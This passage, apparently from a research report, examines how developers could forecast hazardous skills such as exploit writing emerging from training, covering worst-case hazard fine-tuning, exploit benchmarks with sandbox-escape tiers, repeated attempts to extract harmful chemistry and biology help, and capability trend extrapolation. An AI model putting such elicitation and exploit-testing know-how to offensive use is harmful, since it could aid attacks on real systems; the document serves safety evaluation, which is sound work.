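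Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new models. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 models with a changed design and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. To test for false alarms, Howe also made the skill impossible to learn in some runs. The rule raised no false alarms at first, but it raised one in all 10 runs with a language where keeping track of the preceding symbol was useful for another reason. Combining the internal signal with an early change in the model's predictions removed these false alarms.

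A similar problem could arise with hacking. A component that helps a model trace data through a program might develop before the model can write exploits, but it would also help with ordinary debugging. An alarm based on that component alone could go off in every coding run.

The method also requires knowing which precursor component to look for, and nobody has identified one for exploit writing or for planning a biological attack. In Howe's experiments the signal typically appeared late, about 84% of the way to the new skill, so a developer would already have used most of the computation needed to reach it. Howe says the results do not establish that the method would work on frontier models.

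Most other evidence for internal warning signs is weaker because researchers found the signs after the skill had appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all such demonstrations are retrospective. Researchers identify a mechanism in the finished model and then trace it back through earlier checkpoints. A real forecast is harder because they would have to choose the signal in advance.

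### Training toward the hazard on purpose

A small run can also be used to estimate the worst case. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model in 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in two hazardous areas, biology and cybersecurity. It used RL on biological tasks with web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both areas. The results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

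A developer could use the same approach to estimate a rough upper limit for a side effect. Training aimed directly at hacking should improve hacking at least as much as the same amount of ordinary coding practice. If the copy trained on hacking stays below a capability threshold, a copy given a similar amount of coding training probably will too. The developer doesn't need to know exactly how much coding skill transfers to hacking to make this estimate.

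The ceiling applies only to the base model that the developer tested. Post-training builds on what a model already knows, so a stronger base model could exceed the ceiling with the same training, or even with none. Results for gpt-oss are therefore weak evidence about its successors. A planned coding run might also use far more computation than the deliberate one, and a better training method might extract more skill from the same model. The experiment finds only the highest level that one team reached with one budget.

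The approach is also much more informative when the copy stays below the threshold. If the copy crosses it, the developer learns that the model can learn the skill, but not whether coding practice would bring it out. Crossing may be common for strong base models, since a few hundred examples clearly improved hacking in the CTF-Dojo experiments.

### Screening the training data

A developer can also examine the training data before using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work on persona vectors that Anthropic published in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Researchers can find this direction automatically from a written description of the trait. They then measure how far each training example lies along it and flag examples or whole datasets likely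 to strengthen the trait.

This forecast is made before training, but it predicts dispositions rather than capabilities. A model can become better at writing exploits without becoming more malicious. A dataset of ordinary bug fixes, for example, could improve that skill and still score as harmless on every trait, so a low malice score would be poor evidence that a coding dataset won't improve hacking.

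Screening training data by subject is closer to what a developer needs. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, which the same survey describes, researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the initial training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. A developer could search a coding dataset for security tasks and remove them, which would rule out one obvious source of hacking skill. But filtering post-training data can't remove what the base model already knows, and it doesn't measure the effect of the remaining coding tasks.

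### Telling a real change from noise

Suppose a developer finishes a trial run and wants to know whether it raised the success rate on a hacking test from 30% to 35%. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size if the developer made only a few hundred attempts. By a common standard, the comparison should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The number of independent attempts needed for each model is then approximately

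n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where p1 and p2 are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. For 30% and 35%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 attempts per model. A shorter trial would probably produce a smaller change, which is harder to detect. If the score rose only to 32.5%, the developer would need about 5,400 attempts per model.

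Running 1,370 attempts with each of two models is affordable for short questions but not for long simulated attacks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so that many attempts would cost about $8 million to $14 million. For its published results on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI ran 10 attempts per network with each checkpoint.

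A developer could reach 1,360 attempts by trying each of the 40 Cybench challenges 34 times. This would give a precise score for those 40, but the result might not hold for other challenges. Giving both models the same challenges helps, because differences in difficulty then affect both scores.

Extra attempts also can't remove the variation between training runs. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the same run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about 2 points in either direction, so two identical runs could differ by about 4 points, almost as much as the 5-point effect. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 5 points, the developer would need about 16 training runs per domain by the same kind of calculation, even with perfectly measured scores. With a standard deviation of 2 points, about three runs per domain would be enough.

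Hints may reduce the number of attempts a test needs. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on contest mathematics. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as accurately as five attempts without hints. For a hacking test, a developer could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. The researchers suggest this approach for agents but have not tried it. The replay could also hide the effect the developer is looking for, if coding practice mainly improves the steps that the replay supplies.

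## Which easier tests give early warning of a hazardous skill?

A trial run can give warning only if the developer has a test that can detect the change in the model's abilities. Testing the hazardous skill directly is often a poor option, because a partly trained model may score zero and some hazards are too dangerous or expensive to test. Developers therefore use proxy tasks, which are easier or safer tests whose results should predict performance on the hazardous task.

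A good proxy task is cheap and safe enough to run many times. Scores on it rise before the hazardous skill appears and continue to track that skill as models improve. In cybersecurity, tests that give partial credit or allow many attempts have come closest to meeting these criteria. They have shown that a skill would develop, but not how soon.

### Choosing a proxy task

To compare models, the Frontier Model Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, leave the best models room to improve, and give similar results when questions are reworded. The Forum cautions that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability.

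A correlation between two skills across models is not enough to forecast a side effect. The skills may rise together because each new model is better at everything, but stop doing so when a developer trains on only one of them. The Forum lists SWE-bench as a common measure of a model's potential for autonomous work, but if the planned run trains the model to fix software issues, its SWE-bench score will probably rise whether or not any hazardous skill improves. A better test would be one that the training does not target and whose scores changed along with the hazardous skill in past training runs. The published experiments on training agents include almost no such runs.

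### Why pass-or-fail tests warn late

AISI's simulated company network, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Suppose, as with the ten-step exploit earlier, that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, p, and that a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the whole network is then p^32, and the average number of steps it completes before failing is

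p × (1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, it gets about twice as far before failing. But a tester who ran the whole task ten times at each rate and counted only full completions would probably see none. A later rise of only four points per step, from 95% to 99%, then looks like a sudden leap.

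Real attacks don't fit this formula exactly, because an agent can often retry a failed step or find another route, and some steps are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on this network, which in the formula corresponds to a success rate of about 95% per step and one full completion in five attempts. Yet Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, but a few unusually hard steps would also explain the result.

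### Partial credit

Opus 4.6 would have scored zero if only completions were counted. Counting steps showed that it got halfway through the network, which is much more useful for predicting what its successor might do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a coarser version of this scoring, which groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each one the model reaches.

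Another approach is to rank results by severity. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that many security tests count a crash as success, although crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it. They built a ladder of 16 abilities in five tiers, and software checks each ability. The test uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the repair for each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns to get as far up the ladder as it can.

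The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. The last column is the highest tier, where the model runs code of its own choosing.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Partial control inside the sandbox | Access outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
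| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four weakest models mostly stalled after triggering a flaw. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 often gained some control inside V8's sandbox but almost never escaped it. Running out of turns doesn't seem to explain the stalls, because models stopped making progress with widely varying numbers of turns left.

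If the test had ended at the crash, Mythos Preview would have scored 37 and Opus 4.7 would have scored 24. On the top tier, they scored 18 and 0. The middle tier separates models that would all score zero on the top tier, so a developer could use it to follow progress during a trial run.

But a higher score on one tier doesn't guarantee more progress on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained partial control on more flaws than GPT-5.5, yet only GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox. Results also depended on the software around the model. When Lee and Brumley prompted the models mid-run to keep going or submit their work, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained partial control rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini's fell from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw. A developer comparing a model before and after training would have to keep this software fixed, and even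 then the comparison might partly measure how training changed the model's response to such prompts.

### Anthropic's exploit tests of May 2026

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and two other tests, and published the results in May 2026. When they combined the runs with and without extra prompts, Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 21 of the 41 flaws. Among the Claude models, only Opus 4.6 and later ones made any progress inside the sandbox.

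The second test was *ExploitGym* (2026), which covers 898 flaws and scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, with a limit of two hours per task and security defences switched off. Including successes through other flaws, the totals are 226 and 36. The test is large enough that a pass-or-fail score could detect the older model's success rate of less than 2%.

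The third test, SCONE-bench, measures how much simulated money a model can steal by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The researchers used 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next-best model. Scoring by money stolen gives a kind of partial credit, but a single valuable contract can account for most of the total.

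None of this helped anyone anticipate Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues write that when they released their first results on the model, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure it. A developer with the ExploitBench ladder in early 2026 would have seen Sonnet 4.6 gain partial control on 10 flaws and could have concluded that models were moving beyond crashes, but would not have known when the next step would come. Mythos Preview came soon afterwards and reached the top of the ladder on 18 flaws, while Opus 4.7, whose hacking skills Anthropic had tried to hold back, gained partial control on 12 and got no further.

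### Looking for rare successes

A developer can also keep the hazardous test unchanged and give the model many more attempts. By the formula for Pass@N, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 attempts.

RL can build on rare successes if the planned tasks reward the same method. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits were successes of this kind, and Mythos Preview followed soon afterwards. Finding no successes is less informative. For example, Gemma never solved one planning puzzle until it had trained on mathematics.

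The method needs an automatic check, because it produces thousands of answers, too many to read by hand, and it gets expensive for long tasks. One ExploitBench attempt cost about $30 with Opus 4.7 and $204 with Mythos Preview, so 1,024 attempts at a single flaw would cost about $30,000 and $209,000 respectively. Giving partial credit for completed steps provides more information per attempt. In the 32-step example, a model with an 80% success rate per step completes all 32 steps only about once in 1,260 attempts, but a handful of attempts would show that it averages about four steps.

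### Extrapolating from rare behaviour

A developer may be able to estimate how close a model came to succeeding even if a thousand attempts all fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that behaved safely in a small test would give out dangerous chemical or biological information after receiving far more requests.

They began by assigning each prompt a probability that the model would answer it harmfully. A prompt that always seems to fail may have a probability of one in a million, and another may have one in ten thousand. They then looked at how quickly the highest probability grows as the collection of prompts gets larger. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that

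−log Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

where k and c are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithms of these rates, without the minus sign, are 6 and 4, so the tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the logarithm by two-thirds. If each further tenfold increase did the same, the logarithm would be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts, or one harmful answer in 460 tries. For 100,000 prompts it would be about 1.8, or one in 60, so a developer who had never seen a harmful answer would have good reason to expect one.

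Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model. This takes much less compute than sampling, but it's harder to do for a long hacking task that a model can complete in many ways.

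Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of more than 60.

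Their explanation is that the small test may not contain the riskiest kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 usually contained none of them, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict the risk from prompts that work differently. An attacker who discovers a new approach to an exploit would pose the same problem.

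Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its rare failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, the version that changed the model least cut the squared error by a factor of about three. This could help a developer about to release a finished model, but it is less useful before a post-training run because the new training could change the pattern of failures again.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. It used 30% of 7,725 prompts to model the risk in the other 70%. But that extrapolates to little more than twice as many prompts, and the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, so surprises were less likely than in real use.

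All of these forecasts extrapolate from a few prompts to many on an unchanged model, so none of them predicts a side effect, which is a change in the model. They also don't separate skill from disposition, since a model may know a harmful answer but usually refuse to give it. A developer could still use the method to estimate how often the base model would succeed with the best of 100,000 prompts, which would give a better idea of what training might build on.

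### When a test runs out of room

By September 2026, less than four months after its publication, ExploitBench was no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have been trained on the test material, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Lee and Brumley had published their code and the public models' transcripts, which would have made such contamination easier.

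Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped from 100% because the model remembered material about the older flaws, or because the newer ones were harder. Either way, a developer who used the original test as a proxy for the next training run would have learned nothing, because the score could not rise above 100%.

AISI had the same experience with Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. Although AISI designed the test and had access to earlier models' results, it had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

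Tests with several levels of difficulty can last longer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI models for hacking skills, compares the two models on challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite challenges are hard enough to measure improvement in later models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels didn't match how difficult the challenges were for this model. Easy tasks can give early warning of success on hard ones only if models generally master the easy ones first. A developer should check this on several models before relying on it.

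### Knowledge and practical ability

The easiest proxy tasks to run are multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge that could be relevant to biological, chemical and cyber threats. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed it among the commonly used tests for biology, alongside LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Such questions are safe to ask and easy to score, but the scores are little evidence of whether a model can help someone do anything in practice.

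*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 commercial models' knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology with a multiple-choice test, their resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful help, and the usability of their harmful answers. The correlations between these three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, where 1 would mean that two measures ranked the models identically. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every family of models, while the usability of harmful answers varied by no more than 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Someone tracking only the knowledge scores would have inferred a steady rise in danger that the usability scores did not match.

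An AI judge assigned the usability scores, and on average it scored answers 18.4 points higher than human experts did. It also agreed only moderately with the experts about which answers were worse. An answer that looks usable may still fail in a laboratory.

Developers have since added tests that are closer to practical work. In some, the model diagnoses what went wrong in a virology experiment, often from an image, and testers compare its answers with those of experts. In others, some novices work with the model while a control group uses only ordinary online resources. These human trials are the most informative tests, but the Forum calls them extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run one for every model. During a trial run, a developer would probably have to rely on the troubleshooting questions and use human trials only occasionally, to check whether those questions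 still predict anything.

### Finding bugs, and signs that did come first

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* also focuses on practical skill rather than knowledge, and it lists finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities. Testers could therefore have used this distinction by April 2025, the date of its latest version. Yet in 2026 *ExploitGym* described exploitation as a critical missing piece in the testing of AI models.

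Skill at finding bugs rose before skill at exploiting them, as a proxy should, but it gave almost no indication of how long the delay would be. The delay was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only a month after describing the gap between Opus 4.6's skill at finding bugs and its skill at exploiting them. Every model on ExploitBench could trigger at least five flaws, including models that never reached a later stage of exploitation.

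Rare successes on the hazardous task itself seem to have been a better warning sign. Opus 4.6's Firefox exploits are one example. Another is GPT-5.5's single complete exploit on ExploitBench, which came less than four months before GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score, although contamination may account for some of that score. These examples are easy to find because the full skill followed. To judge how worrying a lone success is, developers would also have to count the ones that the full skill didn't follow.

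The clearest warning came from early tests of the dangerous model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its unreleased model Astra had performed so strongly in preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Over the following weeks it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical level. The tests came early enough to affect those delays, but not the decision to start training Astra.

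## How well do trends across past models predict hazardous skills?

Before a run begins, a developer can use the scores of earlier models to forecast a hazardous skill in the new one. It can extend the skill's trend over time, or estimate the next model's general capability and predict the skill from that. Such forecasts have correctly predicted that hacking skill would rise, but it has mostly risen faster than they predicted. A developer also can't use them to judge whether coding is a riskier target domain than another, because earlier models were trained on many domains at once.

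### Two ways to extend a trend

The simpler method fits a curve to a hazard score over time. If the score is a time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate), forecasters usually assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months from now, and D is the doubling time in months. Percentage scores can't keep doubling, so they are fitted with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%.

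The other method has two steps. The forecaster fits a straight line to general capability, G, over time, then fits an S-shaped curve that converts G into the hazard score:

G = c × t + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(m × G + n))

c, d, m and n are constants fitted to past models. Far more models have general scores than hazard scores, so the first step has more data. Models that are no longer near the frontier can also help to fit the second step.

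### Scoring a set of forecasts from 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six versions of these methods. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computation used in its initial training, and predicts test scores either directly or by first predicting a measure of general capability. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's scores across many tests.

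They checked the methods on 38 existing models and six tests of general skills, including mathematics, science and following instructions. They fitted each method to the models released earlier and predicted the best scores among those released later. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, with large errors counting for more.

| General measure | Starting from release date | Starting from computation |
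|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date was most predictive when combined with a general measure of capability. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the comparison is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. None of the six tests measured a hazardous skill.

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues went from release date to Elo to test score, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating. They made one set of forecasts for models in basic agent software and another for models in the best software available. The second set is easier to check against public results:

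| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 90% | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |

The coding forecast was about 8 points too high. The best agents solved 78.8% of SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, according to scores that Zhuo, Ding and colleagues collected. One strong release can close a gap of that size, so the forecast may have been only a few months early.

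The hacking forecast was too slow. Epoch AI says that Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, "essentially saturates" Cybench. If that means a score above 90%, models reached that score about eight months before the central forecast, at the start of the 95% interval. Two tests are too few to establish the method's accuracy, but a developer who relied on it would have had less time to prepare for the hazardous skill than it expected.

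The central forecast was that models would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much with planning.

Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary of the same work (2025) that nearly all the models used for the forecasts predate training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Some of the researchers therefore thought the forecasts were too conservative. A developer faces the same problem whenever it plans a run with a new training method, because its past models show how fast capabilities improved under the old one.

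Forecasters can't fix this just by assuming faster progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt writes that it had seemed plausible that much larger RL runs would lead to a software time horizon of eight hours at 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

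Forecasters then underestimated progress instead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra considered a forecast from a month earlier, that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, too low. Cotra had already raised that forecast from the 20 hours or less implied by the long-run trend.

### How fast hacking and software skills have grown

AISI measures time horizons for hacking at 80% success. Its test suite has self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. Task lengths come from timing experts on over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

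In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The two rates lead to quite different plans:

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Time to go from 1 hour to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 24 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 14 months |

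If a developer's capability threshold corresponded to an eight-hour horizon, the revision would have made the expected crossing ten months earlier. AISI had recalculated the newer estimate with each model left out in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range is much narrower than the change since November, so it greatly understates how wrong a forecast could be.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction".

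Software skills have grown at a similar pace. Using published results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put METR's own figure at about 3.6 months. Acceleration doesn't explain all of the difference, because METR's figure uses a 50% success rate and AISI's uses 80%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so forecasts that extended that older trend would have underestimated software skills by more each year.

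The similar pace doesn't show that coding practice produces hacking skill, because general progress could have raised both.

The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. At METR's latest pace, this would move the date of crossing a threshold by more than four months.

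Equal doublings may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute hacking horizon lies in the easier range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, part of the rapid growth around the time of that model came from crossing this range, and the same rate would be harder to sustain later.

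### Models that broke the trend

Using its cyber index, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). Someone extending that trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in roughly November 2026 instead of April.

The wide interval for Mythos Preview reflects a shortage of suitable tests. Much of its lead came from a few tests on which scores could still rise, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks. A trend based only on older tests, where scores were already near the maximum, would have appeared to hold.

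Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time from 42.6 hours to 15.4. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result may overstate what they could do to a real company. Still, a developer with only GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on this test would have had no trend to extrapolate, because every score was zero.

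Anthropic's general index also rose unusually fast. It combines hundreds of tests, most of them internal, into a single score for each of about 300 models. To look for acceleration, Anthropic divided the history of its best models into an earlier and a later period and fitted a straight line to each. The later line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on the dividing point. Mythos Preview appeared to be above the earlier trend, but its score had large error bars because few of the tests were hard enough for it.

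A forecaster needs to know whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. If it was a one-off jump of seven months, later models would stay seven months ahead of the old trend. If progress had doubled in speed, their lead over that trend would grow by a month every month. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not know whether the change would last.

By November there was evidence that progress had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One reader's redrawn version of METR's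 graph, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), suggests that both explanations may be partly right, since the points also fit well with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

If general capability is now improving twice as fast, a trend fitted to models from before October 2025 will underestimate newer models' hazardous skills, unless those skills have stopped keeping pace with general capability.

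### What general capability leaves unexplained

Anthropic's index raises the possibility that much of Mythos Preview's jump in hacking was part of a broader jump. To separate the two, we can write a model's hazard score as

S = f(G) + e

where f(G) is the score that past models would lead us to expect at general capability G, and e is whatever is left over. A model with a positive e is better at hacking than its general capability suggests.

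Earlier work that Pimpale and colleagues cite found that one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores across ordinary tests. No published study appears to give an equivalent figure for hazardous skills alone. If the figure were also 80% for hacking, and hacking scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across models, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 9 points (20 × √0.2). If the figure were 95%, it would still be about 4.5 points. The side effect in the invented example of coding and office work was 5 points, so a general factor could explain 95% of the variation and still miss an effect that matters to a developer.

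General capability is also hard to measure. Elo and PC-1 are both meant to measure it, but in Pimpale and colleagues' data each accounted for only 74% of the variation in the other. The size of e therefore depends on which measure a forecaster uses.

Hacking involves several skills, which don't always improve together. Irregular found that success rates on short tests of vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. The two models scored 52% and 51% on avoiding detection, although there was plenty of room to improve. A forecast based on overall progress would probably have been too high for evasion, whereas similar forecasts had been too low for exploitation.

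The link between G and practical ability can also be weak. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from a general index with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. The work in those companies is messier than the tasks behind the extrapolation, so the gap doesn't mean the index is wrong about test performance. But the index could badly mislead a developer trying to forecast automated AI research.

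In biology and chemistry, *FUSE* found that newer models knew more, but their harmful answers were about as usable as those of older models. A trend in general capability might therefore overstate the hazard in these fields as well.

### Why trends can't compare target domains

If a developer could train a model on either coding or office work and end up with the same general capability, G, a forecast based on G would give the same hacking score for both plans. Any hacking skill that coding added beyond what office work would add would be in e, which the forecast leaves out.

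Coding training might also raise G more than office-work training does. The hazard score would then rise too, but any other training that raised G by the same amount would also raise it. That extra hazard would come from the model being more capable in general. Coding would be riskier at a given level of capability only if e differed. This distinction is less clear if the general index contains many coding tests, because coding practice would then raise the index directly.

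Trends over time have the same limitation. Release date is a proxy for everything that changed between models, including their size, training methods and data. A forecast based only on release date would be the same whatever the developer chose to train on next.

A developer could try to learn about e from its own records. For each past model, it would calculate how far the hacking score was above or below the score expected from the model's general capability, then check whether models with more coding practice tended to score higher than expected. Outsiders can't do this, because companies don't publish how much of each run went to coding. Even the developer would struggle to separate the effect of coding from everything else that improved over the same period if it had only about ten models and each had more coding practice than the last. Deliberate choices about hacking skills, such as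 OpenAI's vulnerability training for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's attempt to hold back hacking in Opus 4.7, would make the results even harder to interpret.

### The case for using trends anyway

If e is small, a developer may not need to compare domains, because avoiding coding would do little to make an equally capable model less dangerous. It would be more urgent to predict when the developer's models will cross a capability threshold, and trends can help with that.

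*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, offers some support for the idea that a shared factor drives most progress. It finds that software time horizons have been doubling about every 3.5 months, and that Epoch AI's general index also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Because two such different measures sped up together, a developer has some reason to expect hazardous skills to speed up too.

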